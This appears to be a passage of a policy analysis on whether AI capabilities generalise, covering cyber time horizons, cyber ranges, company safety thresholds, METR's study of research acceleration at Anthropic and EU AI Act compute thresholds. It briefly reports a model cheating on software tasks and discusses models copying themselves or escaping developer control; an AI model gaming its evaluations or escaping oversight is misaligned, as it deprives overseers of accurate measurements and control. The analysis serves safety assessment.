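AISI estimated cyber time horizons from its isolated tasks because it had too few cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software from METR's data.

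Peters (2025) had earlier estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% cyber horizon of only 6 minutes, far below METR's software figures. Peters later agreed that how the tasks were timed could explain much of this gap. Many of the estimates were based on completion times from hacking competitions, which aren't very comparable to other human times. If a fast competitor sets the time for a task, the task counts as short, so a model that can do it is measured as having a shorter horizon.

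Peters's work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the study with better data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus found 50% horizons of about three hours for both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 6 minutes to three hours in about eight months would mean doubling about every seven weeks. That is much faster than the trend in either study, so most of the difference must come from the change in method.

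The token budget had a similarly large effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one, though. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, explains that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A model with a 50% chance of passing a task will pass it 75% of the time if it gets a second try after failing, even with no extra tokens. The summary also says the longest task was 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

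AISI had the opposite problem with the newest models it tested, which succeed so often without a token limit that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview passed all six of the tasks that take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always passed five of them, and passed the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI can calculate a horizon with the limit in place, but the result then partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens.

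Comparing individual models' cyber results with METR's software horizons gives a rough idea of how well they agree:

| Model | Cyber result | Software horizon (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon of about 3 hours; never solved The Last Ones | About 12 hours |
| Mythos Preview | Passed every isolated task of 8 hours or more; newer version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts | At least 16 hours (early version) |
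| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved Zero Energy | 11.3 hours, or over 270 if cheating counts as success |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | About a working week, on METR's newer suite |

Mythos Preview beats Opus 4.6 in both columns, and GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in both if cheating doesn't count as success. But the better model in each pair is also the newer one, so the release-date effect could explain most of this agreement.

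Opus 4.6's software horizon was about four times its cyber horizon, though different token budgets could explain much of that gap. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, its 12-hour software horizon would give it about a 40% chance on a 20-hour task such as the cyber range The Last Ones. Someone who knew only that horizon would have expected several successes in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 failed all ten, which would happen less than 1% of the time at a 40% success rate. Models often fail a particular task every time, though, so one range is too little to conclude that Opus 4.6 was worse at cyber operations than at software.

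### What similar growth rates leave open

The similar doubling times for cyber and software skill, 4.7 and 4.2 months, don't show that the two are closely linked or that a score in one predicts a score in the other. That would be true even if the rates were the same, which they may be, since AISI's estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model it leaves out.

A growth rate describes the best results over time and doesn't compare models released together. Suppose two companies each release a model every four months, and each release doubles the company's cyber and software horizons. The first company's model always has twice the cyber horizon of the second's but half its software horizon. Cyber and software horizons then grow at the same rate, even though the model that is better at cyber tasks in each pair is worse at software tasks.

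Similar growth rates also don't imply similar levels. In METR's comparison of domains, horizons for using websites and ordinary programs grew about as fast as those for software but were 40 to 100 times shorter.

These rates may not last. AISI's estimate of the cyber doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months three months later. Over two years, a horizon grows 8-fold if it doubles every 8 months and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

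METR's suite includes cyber tasks, which makes the link between cyber scores and scores on other tasks look stronger than it is. Suppose a quarter of a software suite consisted of cyber tasks that measured exactly the same skill as a separate cyber test, and that scores on both parts of the suite varied equally from model to model. If the cyber test had a correlation of 0.45 with the other three quarters, it would have a correlation of 0.66 with the whole suite. Even if its correlation with the other three quarters were zero, its correlation with the whole suite would be 0.32. The one-quarter share is invented, but any overlap has this effect.

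METR could remove the overlap by recalculating each model's horizon without the cyber tasks. Even then, a strong correlation would be much better evidence that a model good at hacking can also program, which AISI describes as a related skill, than that it can manage a hospital.

### When isolated scores match but range results don't

AISI's study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comes close to testing the reach premise directly. It compared models on isolated tasks and on cyber ranges, so it could check whether models that are equally skilled at individual steps also perform equally well over a long operation.

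| Open model | Closest match on isolated tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Got as far as the older Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Fell below the older Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open models did worse on the range than expected from their scores on isolated tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the isolated tasks, but on The Last Ones it kept pace only until step 11 and then stalled.

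The difference could greatly change an estimate of general capability. Opus 4.6's software horizon was about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's, so someone judging GLM-5.2 by its isolated scores would expect a much longer horizon than someone judging it by the range. Both estimates would be imprecise, because METR's margins of error for both Claude models are very wide.

AISI considers its range comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges but many isolated tasks. It also didn't adapt its setup to the open models, and an unsuitable setup is more likely to cause problems over a long run. The study doesn't show why the models stalled. GLM-5.2 may simply have lacked a hacking skill that step 12 required and the isolated tasks didn't cover. AISI warns against using the study to infer anything about other capabilities.

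Even so, we would expect this result if long operations require something that isolated tasks measure poorly. It also bears on the resemblance premise, because a relation between performance on isolated tasks and on long operations could hold among Claude models and still overpredict how well another developer's model handles a long operation.

A comparison of two OpenAI models points in a similar direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on atomic tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures:

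| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least as well on every test, so in this case the isolated tasks gave the right order. But they were a poor measure of the size of the difference, because two of the three isolated-task scores had reached 100%, while the success rate on long scenarios more than doubled.

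Compounding errors could explain that pattern without any separate planning ability. In a chain of 20 equally difficult steps, a model that gets each step right 93.7% of the time would finish 27% of its runs, and one that gets each step right 97.4% of the time would finish 59%, so a difference of less than four points per step would be enough. This explanation fits the OpenAI models better than it fits GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but still fell behind it.

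### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the public evidence, including about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses.

On an index that combined these benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation.

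The disagreement had two main causes. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. On AISI's expert-level isolated tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the strongest models, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder ones.

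The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

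The claim of a leap holds up for exploitation but remains unproven for finding weaknesses. These two skills are about as closely related as any in cybersecurity. If a seven-month lead in one doesn't establish a similar lead in the other, it certainly doesn't establish one in planning or scientific research. This would be true even if Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvement, as Anthropic believes, because general improvement can raise some abilities much more than others.

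Epoch AI's index also combines isolated tasks with ranges. It summarizes cyber ability better than either alone, but a model could be well ahead of trend on the index by exploiting single weaknesses unusually well. The range results are therefore more useful than the index for judging Mythos Preview's planning.

### From a solved range to other long work

Solving Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model can pursue one objective for many hours and tens of millions of tokens, and devise new methods when known ones fail. No biology result described earlier shows as much. If such a model does badly on a long project in another field, it is probably not because it can't keep working for that long.

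Success on cyber tasks should carry over best to other work with quick feedback, such as tracing a fault in a large computer system or getting someone else's software to run. When an attack step fails, the failure is usually apparent within minutes, and it is clear when the attack has reached its goal.

AISI's first two ranges also did not penalize mistakes that would have set off security alerts, and on Zero Energy nobody responded to an intrusion. A model could therefore keep trying ideas that were unlikely to work. If each idea has a 5% chance of success, fifty independent ideas give a 92% chance that at least one works. Moving a company's accounts to new software requires more caution, because deleting the wrong records may do permanent damage. A model that does very well on ranges could still be too reckless for that job.

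The cyber ranges also don't include other people. Running a project often involves finding out what a client really wants, or noticing that two colleagues have different plans. A model on a range has a fixed objective and never needs to ask whether that objective is the right one.

Failure on a very hard cyber range is weak evidence against general agency, since most competent project managers would fail too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but it could probably finish about half of METR's software tasks that take a person 11 hours, even with every cheating attempt counted as a failure.

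The model that does best on a cyber range may not lead in other fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also led in computer use, science and professional work, and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning. There is good evidence of its general strength, but most of it comes from these direct tests in other fields rather than from its success at hacking.

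A useful experiment would give pairs of models that match on isolated cyber tasks but differ on ranges, such as GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, long projects that involve little computing. If the model that did better on the ranges usually did better on these projects too, ranges would measure an ability to plan and persist that extends beyond hacking. If the two did equally well, the difference on the ranges would more likely come from particular hacking skills. The experiment would need many pairs, and a large enough token budget for each project that neither model failed by running out.

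## What company safety thresholds assume about generality

Companies have to decide which safeguards a model needs long before anyone runs an experiment like that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company adds safeguards. To write such a policy, a company has to take some view of how closely skills are linked, even if it never states that view.

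A separate threshold for each domain makes sense if a model can gain one dangerous skill without the others. A general trigger for new tests makes sense if skills improve together, and an early-warning test makes sense if one skill reliably develops before another. Companies use all three, sometimes in the same policy.

### A threshold for each danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. The third covers AI that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. None covers hacking, though *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations among the skills to keep assessing until the company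 knew where to put a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", which The Decoder lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a more serious Critical level. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" and starts applying safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains.

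| Company | Domains with thresholds | Place of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | One ingredient of the sabotage threshold |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | A research category with no High or Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Spread over the AI research and misalignment levels |

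Long-range autonomy is the closest these policies come to general agentic capability, and no company gives it its own threshold. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought this level of ability called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research category, a label for risks it doesn't yet understand or can't measure well.

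The domain thresholds do include some autonomy, though. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. That requires planning and execution as well as hacking skill. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons also covers a long process, from design to dissemination, but a team of people uses the model and can do the planning. A Critical cyber rating is therefore better evidence of agency than reaching the biological threshold.

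### General triggers for new tests

Full testing is slow, so a company needs a rule for when to repeat it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

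The first condition applies to a model that does notably better on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains", but it defines "notably better" as four times the effective compute. That only works if dangerous skills increase with general scale. Ren and colleagues provide some support for this, at least among the chat models of 2024, whose scores on dangerous biology questions correlated at about 0.91 with training compute.

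The rule would miss a cheap, narrow improvement. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing skill with viruses for about $80, far too little to reach the rule's fourfold threshold. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting its Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment at any time, but the officer would first have to suspect a problem.

The speed of progress determines whether effective compute quadruples before the six-month limit. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of a ninefold rise per year, quadrupling takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would arrive first. If progress were twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 81-fold per year, effective compute would quadruple in 3.8 months, before the limit.

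Anthropic dropped the numerical rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already covered. The trigger still depends on general capability, but people now judge whether a model meets it.

A general trigger can be fairly crude because it decides only when to test, and an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed skill.

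### Tests that should give early warning

The 2025 policy also had a checkpoint for AI research, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model couldn't, Anthropic considered that sufficient to show that it also couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher.

This is a good use of a low score. A researcher's job includes many software tasks of that length, so if elicitation is strong, the inference doesn't depend on a correlation that might not hold in the next model.

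Passing the checkpoint proves much less. If Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its 12-hour horizon would mean passing about 81% of two-hour tasks and 58% of eight-hour ones. Opus 4.6 had arguably reached the checkpoint by February 2026, but five months later Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

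In its current threshold for automated research, Anthropic makes a bolder assumption about the order in which capabilities will emerge. The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It expects AI research to suit models' current strengths and to be easier to assess. When it first added a threshold for AI research in 2024, it also suggested that the ability to automate this work might be an early warning of the ability to automate research in other fields.

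That is an inference from one domain to others, and it depends on the shared-cause and reach premises. AI research is mostly software work with quick feedback, unlike, say, designing a power station.

Anthropic has another reason to track models' skill at AI research, and it doesn't depend on those premises. A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build better models, which may then gain the other dangerous skills. Skill at AI research would therefore be a warning about a model's successors even if it didn't predict the model's own ability in biology.

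### When models crossed the thresholds

The dates on which companies gave their ratings offer a rough test of whether dangerous skills arrive together.

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's safeguards for help with known weapons | Precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | Precaution |
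| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Below Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Judgment, with less confidence than before |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| 10 November 2026 | Expected future Claude models | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Forecast and overall rate of progress |

OpenAI's High rating in cybersecurity came less than seven months after its High rating in biology. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in both, but below High in AI self-improvement. Six months later, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At Anthropic, almost eighteen months passed between the first biological safeguards and the decision on automated research. In that time, software horizons would have grown about sixfold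 on METR's original trend and about thirtyfold on its latest one.

These gaps are weaker evidence for treating the skills separately than they first appear, because a precautionary rating marks only when a company could no longer rule a skill out. The skill itself may have arrived later or not at all. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 gave novices at most a modest benefit. That trial didn't involve weapons, but it suggests that the first biological ratings may have come well before the danger itself, in which case the true gaps were shorter.

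Some thresholds are also much harder to reach than others. Doubling the pace of a leading AI company is much harder than helping a person with a science degree follow a known process. Suppose models had only one general ability, and it grew by 13.6 points a year, the rate Anthropic once measured on its own capability index. Models would then cross a threshold 20 points higher than another almost eighteen months later. You would therefore expect the gap at Anthropic whether models had completely separate skills or a single ability and one threshold was harder to reach than the other.

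Comparing models is more informative than comparing dates. Anthropic rated Opus 5's skill at AI research as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, but Opus 5 was substantially worse at exploiting software. A single ability can't explain that difference, wherever the thresholds are. The comparison covers only two models, one of which had no specific cyber training, but it shows that a rating in one domain can be wrong for another, even within one company's models.

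A company's safety thresholds can also omit a dangerous capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking ability, and stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this. The policy had no cyber threshold, but Anthropic noticed the danger because it ran cyber tests anyway.

### A capability index in the release decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most general in the three policies. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. A doubling in the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" (two years' progress in one year) would also meet it, provided that automation was a plausible reason for much of the increase. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it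 has sustained over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

Checking this requires a single number for capability. Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of the ECI, and the Mythos Preview system card has a section on where the model falls in the trend. In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above the line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

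A single jump of that size wouldn't double the rate of progress, because a normal year plus the jump comes to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount. Anthropic also attributed the gain to causes other than AI's help with research, so the model didn't meet the second part of the test either. The unusual gain was visible in the index, but explaining it required knowing how Anthropic had built the model.

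Other evidence about automation was weak at the time. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and said the argument overlooked a large acceleration that fell short of full automation.

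Companies also use general measures less formally when making decisions. Anthropic began its assessment of Opus 5 by noting that the model wasn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This is the relative capability argument that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Together with tests that found no worrying new behaviour, it supported the same "very low" rating for alignment risk.

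METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using 212 benchmark scores as well as its own tests. The errors in those scores are probably correlated, since most benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. If the correlation between each pair of errors were just 0.1, averaging all 212 scores would reduce noise only about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

Anthropic concluded that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The second conclusion is reassuring only if the trend isn't speeding up, and METR reported soon afterward that it was.

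### METR's study of research at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

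The main measurement was again the AECI:

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The best estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling. If we read the interval as a probability, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

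The choice of models matters even within Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows the same chart with different models left out. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. That would be an acceleration, but less than a doubling. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which is 2.1 times the 13.6 points in the Opus 4.7 system card. If the scale stayed the same between the two documents, the choice of baseline is enough to move Anthropic across its own threshold.

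METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Readers can't check the reasoning because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

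Two assessments of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold followed within days. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning.

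On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about the direction of the company's research.

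This makes the threshold an odd guide to what any model can do, because it measures a company's pace, which also depends on staff, computing power and ideas. Two companies could use the same model in their research, and only one might double its pace.

Cotra's reasoning about staff shows how far pace and autonomy can come apart. Better methods are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

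discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stayed the same, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and good ones become harder to find. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

Those numbers are very large, but METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A tenfold speed-up is strong evidence that models are useful across much of a researcher's day, but it doesn't show whether a model could choose a year's research and complete it.

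Crossing the threshold has fewer automatic consequences than it once would have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version requires the company to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold, and to delay development only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic nevertheless paused, at least in part, on 30 November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

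### Perplexity as a limit on capability

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This scheme needs a measure of capability that every company can use, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

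Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

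Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. It also changes smoothly, so it can reveal small improvements long after a set of exam questions has become too easy. And because text covers so many subjects, getting better at predicting all of it should require getting better at many things. Perplexity is the natural measure to use in what Epoch AI calls the deep world, where one ability drives the rest.

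Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Earlier evidence supports the first of these points. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Under a perplexity limit, the better reasoners would have counted as less capable. Much of the recent progress on long tasks has come since models learned to reason before they answer. A developer can train that skill through practice at tasks without making the model any better at predicting ordinary prose.

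That is also why a limit on perplexity could encourage reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep using reinforcement learning to make its models better agents without changing their official perplexity score, which is close to the opposite of what the limit is for.

A company under a limit wants to look weak, and it could easily game the measure by making its model's probabilities flatter, which raises perplexity without changing which word the model ranks as most likely. Even honest companies would need to agree on details such as how to split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 15. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this problem, but not the other two.

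Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but they don't show that a general limit is a bad idea. The AECI also has problems. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how well its figures reflect broader real-world ability.

### Thresholds by domain or for capability as a whole

Separate thresholds are practical because companies build most safeguards for one domain at a time. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does not prevent hacking, so a company needs to know which skill a model has. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. Separate thresholds also catch dangerous specialized models. The protein-design program RFdiffusion would have a negligible score on any general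 index, but a program like it could still be dangerous if someone trained it on harmful proteins.

A company can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. A model that improves at everything may gain several dangerous skills at once, including some that nobody tests for. Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a mild example, because Anthropic had long been watching cyber skills and had tests ready. A company might first learn of a less familiar danger from an incident.

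A general threshold would also cover unfamiliar dangers, and it fits some familiar ones better than a domain-specific one does. An AI system would need to plan, persist and recover from setbacks to escape its developer's control, and whether it was better at chemistry or law wouldn't matter much. Filtering virology out of a model's training data can keep the model below a biological threshold, but it doesn't reduce those abilities.

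But a general threshold is only as good as its measure, and the available measures mostly capture something other than general agentic capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and the rate at which it rises reflects a company's progress. A model could be far below a limit on any of these measures and still be unusually good at working alone for a week, or be well above the limit and still need someone to check its work every hour.

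This objection has no easy answer for now, so it makes sense to use general measures to decide when to test and domain results to decide which safeguards to apply. Long-range autonomy still needs its own test. A company could begin with a rough one in which the model works alone on a few dozen week-long projects in largely unrelated fields, and people grade the results by hand. Grading would be slow and the graders would sometimes disagree, but the test would directly measure long-range autonomy, which companies now have to infer from results in hacking and biology and from the pace of their own research.

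## What laws assume about generality

A law has to last longer than a company's own thresholds, which the company can revise whenever it learns something new about its models. Companies also need to be able to work out whether the law applies to them, preferably before they train a model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York all chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for general capability. They infer danger from generality, the reverse of inferring generality from a dangerous skill.

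### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't give a way to measure either, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, considers it infeasible to list the abilities a model would need. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative criterion, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Language matters because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

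The figure of 10²³ is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. For many language models, developers can estimate compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission's examples show that a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it.

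Evidence about what a model can do overrides the compute threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A model below the threshold still qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

Generality in this sense means breadth, regardless of task length. A model that can answer short questions in fifty fields meets the definition, and so does one that can run a month-long project in each. The Act doesn't define "AI agent" either, as the European Commission acknowledges on its help pages.

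### From compute to systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

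The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the line. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list in Annex XIII of what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its tools
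- the number of users, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

Autonomy is the closest item to general agentic capability, but it has no stated weight or minimum level.

The reasoning behind the threshold appears in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Compute is one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The risks in question are very varied. The Act's recitals mention major accidents, biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control over a model. Using one number for all of them requires a chain of assumptions:

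compute → general capability → skill in each dangerous domain → risk of serious harm

Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation between compute and general capability, so that link has good support, at least for older models. The link from general capability to each dangerous skill is a form of the shared-cause premise, and it fails for a model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data. The last link depends on the kind of harm, since a model needs less autonomy to be misused by a person than to escape its developer's control.

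An error at the start of the chain is more serious than one in the middle, because a dangerous model classified as ordinary is exempt from the mandatory risk assessment. An error in the middle may only lead a developer to run some unnecessary tests.

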